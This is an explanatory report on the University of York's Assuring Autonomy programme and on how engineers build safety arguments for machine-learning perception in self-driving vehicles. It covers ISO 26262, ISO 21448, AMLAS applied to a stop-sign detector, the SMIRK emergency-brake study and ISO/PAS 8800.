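# The Assuring Autonomy International Programme and the safety of self-driving vehicles

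## 2018 to 2020: the programme begins, and why car safety standards did not fit machine learning

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a research programme at the University of York, in England, on how to show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe enough to use. It ran from 2018 to 2023 with £12 million from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds engineering safety. John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York, directed it. The programme funded 26 demonstrator projects, in which partners around the world tested safety methods on particular systems. University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* also lists 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained. These figures don't measure whether the methods work. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), also at York and directed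 by McDermid, took over in 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* values the new partnership at £10 million.

The programme's subjects included self-driving vehicles, healthcare and shipping. The car industry already had a detailed safety standard, ISO 26262, but its committee had written it for software that people program line by line. A self-driving car usually detects pedestrians with a machine-learning component, which is software that learns to tell a person from a lamp post by training on thousands of labelled images, rather than by following a rule that a programmer wrote.

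### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so engineers often draw them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York researchers developed in the 1990s, is a way of doing so with boxes and arrows. A claim sits at the top, with the context in which it should hold. A strategy breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence sits at the bottom. A firm that wanted to run a driverless shuttle might begin like this:

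- Claim: the risk that the shuttle hits a pedestrian is acceptably low.
- Context: a mapped two-mile route, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 20 mph.
- Strategy: argue separately that the shuttle detects pedestrians, that it decides to stop in time, and that the brakes then stop it.
- Evidence: detection results on images from the route, simulated stops, and braking distances from a test track.

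The context line is the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. If the firm starts running the shuttle at dusk, the daylight images no longer support the claim, although nothing in the shuttle has changed.

### What the two car standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki (2018), two engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, examined its software rules in detail in a long technical report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. The standard's process begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, rate the risk, and set a safety goal for each hazard. They then refine these goals into requirements for hardware and software. The risk rating is called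 an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, and runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest.

For software, Part 6 of the standard lists 83 methods, including coding rules, inspections and several kinds of test, and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the integrity level. The underlying assumption is that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level. The safety case is therefore largely a record that engineers took the required steps with adequate care, and they do not have to measure an error rate and show that it is low enough.

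If a connector in a car's forward-facing camera works loose and the picture freezes, that is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. The engineers should have foreseen that the car might keep driving without a live view of the road and given the hazard a high integrity level. They should also have built in a check for frozen frames and a fallback, such as a second sensor and a controlled stop.

A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when the camera and computer work perfectly. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as intended, so this case falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO (2022) calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause a hazard without any fault. The fog is the triggering condition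 that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. The developers can improve the detector, add a sensor that copes better with fog, or take fog out of the ODD.

Developers can anticipate some hazards, such as fog, but may not foresee others, such as the detector missing a pedestrian who is carrying a mattress. ISO 21448 therefore has separate clauses for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can test the known ones individually. They have to search for the unknown ones through long drives and simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, they might derive a tolerable accident rate from traffic statistics and use it to set the number of hours that the car must drive without behaving dangerously.

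A preliminary version of this second standard came out in 2019, and the full version, which extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, only in 2022. Salay and Czarnecki found that the draft they had dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in tests of the whole vehicle, but had no counterpart to Part 6 for the software itself. A team training a pedestrian detector in 2018 could look up what kind of hazard a missed pedestrian was, but had no standard for how to build and check the detector.

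### Where a learned component breaks the scheme

Salay and Czarnecki found two obstacles to applying Part 6 to a detector like the team's. The first is that Part 6 assumes engineers can specify completely what a component must do and then check each stage of the work against that specification. A specification covers inputs that nobody has tried, whereas training images are only examples, which may leave out rare and dangerous cases or go out of date as the streets change. The second obstacle is that people cannot read a neural network. An inspector can spot a bad rule in a programmer's code, but can learn very little from a network's numerical weights about whether it will overlook someone in a wheelchair.

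To estimate the damage, Salay and Czarnecki went through the standard's verification methods, such as inspection and static analysis, and its testing methods. They marked each as usable or not under each obstacle, and gave a "highly recommended" method twice the weight of a "recommended" one. These are the shares that survive, averaged over the four integrity levels:

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
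|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector built on a neural network faces both obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but a method is useful only if it works despite both, so the shares can be no higher than 26% and 52%. The figures rest on the two engineers' own judgement of each method, and count methods without measuring how much each one improves safety.

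The assessments of individual requirements were more mixed than the table shows. Rules against recursion or the free use of pointers do not apply to a trained network, whereas the advice on fault tolerance applies well. The advice on testing mostly applies too, but under Part 6 every failed test is serious, because programmers can in principle remove any error that a known input exposes. A trained network normally gets some of its test images wrong, and retraining it does not bring that number to zero.

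Salay and Czarnecki wanted to keep the standard and amend it. Their first new requirement was that engineers must not use machine learning for a safety function they can program. Detecting obstacles within 10 metres would stay with conventional software and sensors such as radar. Detecting pedestrians within 10 metres could use machine learning, since nobody can define a pedestrian completely. For functions that use machine learning, engineers would write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the data. The specification might state that no pedestrian is over eight feet tall and that adding snow to a picture must not change the answer. This helps only to a limited extent, because a rule that mentions legs and a head needs a definition of a leg, which is no easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian. The proposal also assumes that machine learning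 sits inside separate components, so it leaves out designs where one network turns sensor data directly into steering.

Researchers at York later took much the same view. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argued that autonomy does not overturn existing safety processes, but that engineers have to supplement them, above all where systems use machine learning to perceive and decide.

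### Specification, blame and compensation

A missing specification also causes ethical and legal problems, which *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) examined. Simon Burton worked on vehicle safety at the car supplier Bosch, and his co-authors included McDermid as well as a lawyer and a philosopher from York. The paper described three gaps and attributed all of them to the same causes: surroundings too varied to describe in full, systems too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

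The semantic gap is the difference between what the makers want the car to do and what they manage to specify. Burton and colleagues thought that machine learning only moves this problem. A network can learn what nobody could write down, but the makers must then show that the learned behaviour matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it scores "road sign" higher, although a human sees no difference between the frames. The remedies in use at the time all narrowed the car's task, for instance by keeping it to certain stretches of motorway, or to a mapped part of a city with a safety driver on board.

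The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. On the usual philosophical account, people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have known the consequences. Engineers may lack both control and knowledge when a car does something they did not foresee. Burton and colleagues thought the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway vehicle should hit, mattered little because engineers design cars to avoid such situations. They worried more about ordinary judgement calls, such as crossing a solid white line to get round an obstacle. They suggested that a mixed team work through such cases in simulation, adjusting its verdicts on particular cases and its general principles until the two fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This would give designers more control and foresight, but Burton and colleagues conceded that it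 does not settle blame for harms that stem from events after the design stage.

The liability gap concerns who compensates the victim. Under English law, someone injured by an employee's negligent driving can claim from the employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so a firm that replaces the driver with software escapes this liability. The victim can still claim against the manufacturer, but must show that the product was defective when it left the factory or that the manufacturer was at fault, and both are hard to prove for a system that keeps learning. Burton and colleagues proposed making the user liable as if the system were an employee. For cars in Britain, this gap was already the least pressing of the three, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had made insurers pay victims and the Law Commissions were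 reviewing the rest of the law on automated vehicles. There was no such provision for delivery robots and other machines.

### Building the argument, and trying it on a golf cart

Burton and colleagues wanted safety cases to explain how developers had identified and addressed each gap. They thought the argument for an automated car must cover hazards from the driving function itself, failures elsewhere in the vehicle, misuse, and dangerous situations that other road users create. In May 2020, the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* announced a report by Burton and Richard Hawkins, a researcher on the programme, on how to organise such an argument. Burton and Hawkins divided it into its key elements and reviewed the available methods for each.

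In a series of posts on the same subject, Burton wrote that developers should support their claims about a car's safety with evidence, and could use a notation such as GSN to let readers trace the links between the two. Because good practice was still unsettled, he said they also needed a confidence argument, which explains separately why the evidence supports the claims. For example, a high score on test images is weak evidence of safety if the images do not resemble real roads.

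The series ended with *Automated driving and safety*, in which Burton (2021) wrote that there will always be situations the system handles badly and that the meaning of "safe enough" was uncertain. He thought it unrealistic to expect developers to reach adequate safety before launch and then maintain it for the vehicle's lifetime, so they would have to keep revising the safety case with experience from the road. He also wanted regulators to specify what a firm must argue and let the firm decide how to argue it. This was a plan for an argument, and the evidence had still to be gathered. York's AMLAS method, from 2021, covered machine-learning components in detail.

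TIGARS, a project that the AAIP partly funded, did have a vehicle, a self-driving golf cart with a stereo camera, a lidar (a laser distance sensor) and YOLO, a widely used neural network for detecting objects. The project's partners were the London safety consultancy Adelard, City University in London, two Japanese universities and the Japanese company Witz. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), their report, covers simulation, mathematical verification, backup systems, security and standards. Bloomfield and colleagues tested the cart in a fully virtual world, and also on rollers in a small laboratory, with printed panels representing cars and people.

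The network often classified the panel with a picture of a car on it as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, so this result is weak evidence about performance on real roads. Other faults are harder to attribute to the panel. The cart sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close, and after a single brake command it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The lidar was meant to act as a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or misjudged the distance. The poor detection, the braking fault and the blind-spot failure had not appeared in the simulation. The simulation also ran slightly slower than real time, and its timing varied between runs, so the engineers could not repeat a test exactly. This was one golf cart at an early stage of development, but the disagreement between simulator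 and laboratory matters because demonstrating a car's safety by test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles or more.

Bloomfield and colleagues first recommended that developers plan the safety argument as part of the design and put more work into the reasoning that links evidence to claims. Developers should also use diverse components and safety monitors, so that less depends on any one network, but should not assume that these components and monitors fail independently. The golf cart's lidar illustrates why a monitor needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked for an introductory guide for technology firms new to vehicle safety.

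Researchers had put much effort into mathematical proofs of pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change a network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that such proofs do not support a claim that the whole vehicle is safe. They thought useful proofs might still be possible for networks that plan a route, but that for some vision networks the properties that matter to safety may be impossible to verify.

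## 2021 to 2025: building a safety argument for a stop-sign detector

In February 2021 the AAIP published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote the method, said the team had not found a clear and detailed assurance process to run alongside the development of a learned model (University of York, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components*, 2021). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method with short examples, mostly from driving and medicine.

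In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) later applied all six stages to one component, a camera-based stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. They call the example illustrative and give no test results from a real detector, so its figures show how the argument is structured and are not evidence that any car is safe.

At each stage, the engineers record their work and use these records to fill in an argument pattern, a GSN template with blanks for the details of the system.

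| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the car; descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the detector | Safety requirements for the detector | The detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the detector | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking them | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the detector's |
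| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements, three data sets, and a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | A chosen model, a development log and internal test results | The team developed the model in an adequate way |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and separate verification data | Test results and any mathematical proofs | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen |
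| 6. Deployment | The verified model, the system descriptions and the target hardware | A log of assumptions and the results of integration tests | The detector still meets its safety requirements inside the car |

The team may go through the stages several times. If the model fails verification, for example, they may have to collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

### Scoping

Scoping starts with the car, and the requirements at this stage would be the same if the detector used no machine learning. The engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance and calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The distance at which the car must detect a sign depends on its top speed and how well it brakes in bad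 conditions.

False detections are also hazardous, because a driver behind may run into a car that brakes for no reason. A sign in the wrong place can have the same effect, for instance if the car stops on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. Paterson and colleagues set three requirements:

- The detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
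- The chance that it reports a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues treat the vehicle analysis behind these figures as largely outside the method, so the argument pattern includes an explicit assumption that the engineers have identified the right requirements for the detector. If they have not, the car can be unsafe even if every later stage succeeds.

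### Why the car has to combine frames

Paterson and colleagues give no speed or frame rate, so this report's own calculations are for a car travelling at 30 mph with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The frame rate is the one in Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues' *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), an earlier study by York and Bosch.

At 30 mph the car travels 13.4 metres a second, so it covers 80 metres in about six seconds. The camera takes about 179 frames in that time. The detector can miss the sign in about nine of them and still meet the first requirement.

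A false-detection rate of 1% allows one false stop sign per 100 frames, which is one every 3.3 seconds if the errors are independent, or more than 1,000 an hour. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so the decision software has to combine several frames before it acts. If it waited for five detections in a row, independent errors would cause a needless stop only about once in ten years of continuous driving. The wait would take a sixth of a second, during which the car would travel about two metres. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for a pedestrian detector that cannot reach its required 80% accuracy in every frame, which is to use the majority result from a series of frames.

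However, errors in neighbouring frames are often not independent. If a round red advertisement looks like a stop sign in one frame, it will probably look like one in the next. If every false detection lasted a second, the detector could produce one every 100 seconds and still be wrong in only 1% of frames. A five-frame rule would stop none of them. Missed signs raise the same problem. If testers pool the frames from 20 signs, a detector could detect 19 of them in every frame, miss the last one completely, and still score 95%.

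Real detectors can make persistent errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that tracked a non-existent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and another that missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. These two cases don't show how common such errors are.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example of how much the independence assumption can matter. Tracking software has followed a car for some time when a detector with a 5% miss rate misses the car for three frames in a row. The software calculates an 11% probability that the car is still there if it treats the misses as independent, and 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist.

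In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that combining frames improved the recognition of traffic signs in series of images taken as a car approached. But they warned against multiplying the error probabilities of the individual frames, because errors in different frames are usually not independent.

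How strongly errors in successive frames depend on one another varies with the cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the example of a car judging the position of an oncoming vehicle. Rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a reflective surface on the other vehicle affects all of them. They therefore calculate the chance of a dangerous run of errors separately for each condition. The stop-sign requirements would need something similar, or at least a limit on how long an error may last.

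### Requirements: one score for three needs

In the second stage, the engineers turn the detector's requirements into ones they can measure on a trained model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision (mAP), a common score for object detectors.

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps closely enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If engineers lower the confidence at which the detector reports a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision across object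 classes, where a perfect detector scores 1.

The model must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. It must also keep to that score across these conditions:

- rain and fog, each from none to high
- glare, from none to an angle of 60 degrees
- normal, bright and dark surroundings
- signs with up to 50% of their area obscured
- signs with no damage, minor damage or severe damage

Paterson and colleagues say that mAP gives a weighted assessment of all three safety requirements, since it reflects missed signs, false detections and the position of the boxes. But they say a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance, so they allow engineers to use the score only if they also show that a model reaching 0.90 meets the three original requirements.

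This is hard to show for false detections. Suppose, in another of the author's own examples, that a detector finds the sign in 950 of 1,000 frames with a sign, and reports a false sign in 2% of frames without one, which is twice the permitted rate. If the test set has 1,000 frames without a sign, there are 20 false detections and the precision is 98%. With 10,000 such frames, there are 200 false detections and the precision falls to 83%. The detector is equally unsafe in both cases, but its score depends on the mix of test images. mAP also averages over many confidence settings, whereas the car will use only one.

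For position, Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate real distances from the video images and show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also has too little overlap. Otherwise, a model could pass the overlap test while putting signs in the wrong place.

Other researchers have found similar problems with general scores. *EPSM* (2025), a paper that proposes a safety metric for perception, includes a scenario in which the system fails to detect a vehicle on a collision course. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Salay and colleagues propose counting only the errors that can contribute to a crash, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres, and deriving the permitted rate of each type of error from a limit on crashes. Burton, Gauerhof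 and colleagues had said before AMLAS, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), that developers need to show that the score they measure correlates with the performance that safety requires.

An mAP of 0.90 may therefore be a convenient training target, but the safety case still needs separate results for missed signs, false detections and position.

### Data

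The third stage covers the images, which largely take the place of a written specification. Engineers set requirements for four properties of the data:

- **Relevance:** the images must resemble those from the car's own camera, and the signs must be ones found on UK roads. In the example, the team uses images from Germany and removes signs that do not apply in the UK. The camera is a different one, but has the same resolution and comparable performance.
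- **Completeness:** there must be images for every viable combination of the listed conditions. The team finds too few with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
- **Accuracy:** each labelled box must contain the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it. The team trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample of their work.
- **Balance:** there must be equal numbers of images for each sign in the Highway Code. The team merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus images of speed limits.

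Completeness is demanding because the listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations by the author's count, even before considering different roads or backgrounds. Some of these combinations will not occur in practice, but the team has to justify leaving them out.

The team divides the images into development data, internal test data and verification data, and keeps the verification data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who know which images a model fails on can train it to handle those images without fixing the wider weakness behind the failures.

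Gauerhof and colleagues had found gaps in JAAD, a public data set of videos from North America and Eastern Europe. They wanted a car to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and miss them in no more than one frame in five. JAAD had no British crossings and no fog, and most of its pedestrians were too close to the camera.

They also trained a network on this data and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who would generally be farther away. They could not test the one-in-five requirement because they lacked the software to follow detections from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues found this study compelling as an illustration, but said it offered no general way to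 derive the detector's requirements from the car's.

### Learning and verification

For the fourth stage, the example team chooses YOLO, the type of network that the TIGARS project used on its golf cart. They start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck, assuming that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes, and record their reasons in a log. Training is partly random, so they produce many candidate models and test each on the internal test data.

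If several candidates meet the limits on both missed signs and false detections, the team looks for a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other candidate beats on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. In an invented example, model A misses 3% of signs and has a false-detection rate of 0.8%, while model B misses 4.5% and has a false-detection rate of 0.2%. Neither is better on both, so the team has to decide whether a missed sign or a needless stop matters more for this car. The team could discard a third model with rates of 4.6% and 0.9%, because it would be worse than A and B on both kinds of error.

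In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data. By design, this set contains a large share of difficult but realistic images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The testers want to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver.

They also use DeepCert, a tool that represents fog as a gradual change to an image and can prove that changes below a given strength will not alter the model's classification. In an illustrative graph, mAP falls as the fog thickens and drops below 0.90 at a strength of 0.5. If the car will normally drive only in thinner fog, the team can argue that the model is robust enough.

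To make that argument, the team must work out what a strength of 0.5 means on a real road, for example in metres of visibility, and compare it with the "high" fog in the requirements. The proofs apply only to the images in the verification set. Proofs about the position of boxes need another technique, which handles only small changes to an image. Formal methods are also hard to apply to networks as large as those in many industrial products, so testing remains an essential part of the evidence.

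### Deployment and the open questions

In the sixth stage, the team installs the model on the car's computer. The hardware is as planned, but it needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version of the software they used for development. Converting the model stores the network's weights with less numerical precision, which reduces the computing power needed but can make the detector less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware and checks the results against the three original requirements.

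Monitoring continues once the car is in use. If the detector no longer meets its requirements, the car should switch to another component or a safer mode. Engineers also have to check whether the requirements still suit the conditions. When a York team and its partners applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they found hazards during deployment that they had not identified during design.

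Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the data's desired properties on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid over the system's life.

The stop-sign example raises all three. The link between an mAP of 0.90 and the original requirements still needs evidence. It is also unclear why equal numbers of every Highway Code sign would make a stop-sign detector safer, or how many images of each combination of conditions are enough. Monitoring is difficult because nobody labels the images while the car is driving, so the car cannot directly count the signs it misses. It can check for likely causes of error, such as poor light or images unlike the training data, but a detector may also miss a stop sign on a clear day.

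## 2021 to 2026: fitting the argument to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

AMLAS covers only one component and relies on safety requirements that somebody else has to supply. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advised developers to use it alongside other documents, including the preliminary version of ISO 21448. A carmaker that follows this advice still has to work out which results from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to use in the AMLAS argument, and where the AMLAS evidence fits in the work those standards require.

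York does not appear to have published a clause-by-clause mapping of AMLAS to the ISO standards. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, has mapped the objectives of AMLAS to those in its own guidance on autonomous systems, which is separate from the ISO standards. In Sweden, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) combined AMLAS with ISO 21448 while developing an emergency brake. Their paper, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, is the nearest thing to a worked example for cars.

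### How the stages correspond

The table below is an unofficial reconstruction that draws on Borg and colleagues' account of the ISO 21448 process, Salay and Czarnecki's study of ISO 26262, and Paterson and colleagues' description of AMLAS.

| AMLAS stage | ISO 21448 (nothing has broken) | ISO 26262 (malfunctions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Risk analysis identifies hazards such as a missed pedestrian, which lead to requirements for the detector | Hazard analysis sets safety goals and integrity levels for faults such as a frozen camera picture |
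| 2. Requirements | Triggering conditions within the ODD, such as fog, become robustness requirements | Engineers refine the safety goals into software requirements |
| 3. Data | The images must cover the known triggering conditions, and newly discovered ones lead to new data requirements | Little counterpart, because Part 6 assumes a complete written specification |
| 4. Learning | If the remaining risk is too high, the team changes the function, for example by retraining the model | Rules on software design and coding, some of which do not suit a trained network |
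| 5. Verification | Tests of known hazardous scenarios | Software tests against the requirements |
| 6. Deployment | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios with the whole system, then monitoring in operation | Integration tests of software, hardware and vehicle |

If the analysis under ISO 21448 shows that fog can hide a pedestrian from the camera, the engineers might decide that the detector must work in fog with visibility as low as 100 metres. This becomes a robustness requirement in the second stage of AMLAS. The team then needs foggy images in the third stage and tests the model on different foggy images in the fifth.

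Now suppose test drives show that the detector also misses people when low sun reflects off a wet road. Nobody had listed this condition, so the verification data probably contained few examples of it. The scenario is now known, and the team goes back to the second stage with a new requirement. Good results on the verification data are mainly evidence about known scenarios, so the team needs a separate argument that the unknown ones are rare enough.

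### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues, who work at the research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering firms, developed it in a two-year project and published the code, the data and the complete safety case. They believe theirs was the first full application of AMLAS by people who had not written the method, although the developers of AMLAS gave them a workshop. SMIRK assists a human driver, so it is much simpler than a self-driving car.

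SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If one is less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then compares the detected object with the training data, and SMIRK ignores the detection if the two differ too much. Borg and colleagues call this check a safety cage. If the detection also satisfies some simple rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be in the air, SMIRK brakes at full power.

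The team began with ISO 21448 and held a workshop to analyse the hazards, where they identified two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver would still be able to brake. It might also brake for no reason, which could be fatal too, and the driver could do almost nothing about it. The team turned both hazards into requirements for the detector and from then on followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS together. They used ISO 21448 to account for the sensors, software and brakes, and AMLAS to decide what evidence the machine-learning component needed. They found the two processes compatible, even though they had built a prototype before applying either.

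AMLAS calls for 34 artefacts (documents and other evidence). Six are blank argument patterns, six are the completed arguments, and the other 22 are the remaining inputs and outputs of the six stages. Borg and colleagues produced all 34 for a very small ODD. It covered a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h (about 43 mph), no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright.

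All the images came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures. Scripts moved each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, which made 4,928 in total. In another 100 scenarios, a geometric shape such as a cone crossed the road. The team trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on these three figures, with the following results:

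| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, but Borg and colleagues concluded that it met every requirement with the safety cage. The last row is less clear, because the written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame runs to contain more than one miss, whereas the test allowed 3%. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, which passes the test but fails the written requirement.

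Within 80 metres, the safety cage cut false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Across all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses were images of the construction worker. The cage is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, and he probably looked too different from the three people in the training data. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the cage has rejected, so more frames would not correct such a mistake. In the simulated drives, however, SMIRK braked for the worker in all four scenarios that included him.

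Borg and colleagues ran 25 such drives with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 36 mph and had barely slowed when it hit her. In the other, the car slowed from 25 to 7 mph before the collision. Both drives count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to prevent every collision. In 13 further drives with geometric shapes, SMIRK never braked.

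The simulator limits what can be concluded from these results. Nothing appeared on the road unless the team had scripted it, so there was little that the detector could misclassify as a person. The human figures all had one radar signature, and the shapes all had another. The safety cage was unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range.

The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what counted as a false detection, because a badly fitting box around a real pedestrian counts as one. Most of the false detections that remained with the safety cage in place were badly fitting boxes around distant children, for whom the car should brake.

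The industrial partners were also so wary of liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what, and warned that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Borg and colleagues thought SMIRK's requirements would also apply to real cars, but expected the work on data and deployment to change the most.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and York's part in it

ISO published a specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. The August draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), connects AI development to both older standards. For malfunctions, engineers use adapted clauses from the parts of ISO 26262 on system development, software and supporting processes. For functional insufficiencies, they extend the approach of ISO 21448 with a causal model, which helps them trace a weakness to its source and choose requirements and countermeasures. An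 annex covers where Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 do not suit machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki did for Part 6 in 2018.

The clauses on requirements, design choices, data, verification and operation follow roughly the same order as stages 2 to 6 of AMLAS. Another annex has an example argument for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As in AMLAS, the hazard analysis has to come from elsewhere. The scope is wider than that of ISO 21448 and includes, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

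ISO thought the uses of AI were too varied, and the technology was changing too fast, to set detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. The draft instead focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. A team training a pedestrian detector in 2024 therefore had much more guidance than one in 2018, but still had to justify its own error rates.

Simon Burton worked with York on safety arguments while at Bosch and now holds the university's chair in systems safety. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site and so a weak source for the details of his role, describes him as convenor of the ISO working group and leader of the work on ISO/PAS 8800.

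Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS has supported industry guidance for cars, citing ISO/PAS 8800. Their footnote for this claim leads to the specification's entry in ISO's catalogue, whereas their footnote on healthcare leads to National Health Service guidance written specifically for AMLAS. Burton's position and the similar structure of AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 make some influence plausible, but do not show which parts of the specification, if any, came from AMLAS.

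### From the component to the vehicle

SMIRK's two collisions illustrate that a car can still hit someone when its detector works correctly. York's method for the whole system is Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), first published in July 2022. The July 2026 revision, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), mainly changed the last of its eight stages, on verification. McDermid is a co-author.

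In SACE, engineers first define where the vehicle will operate and what it will do there, and then look for hazardous scenarios. They write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the vehicle must behave to keep the risk from those scenarios acceptable, and turn it into safety requirements. At each level of the design, they must either have evidence that a requirement is met or pass it down to the next level. They must also deal with failures that the design could introduce. When a requirement reaches a machine-learning component, they use AMLAS, which depends on the analysis that SACE provides.

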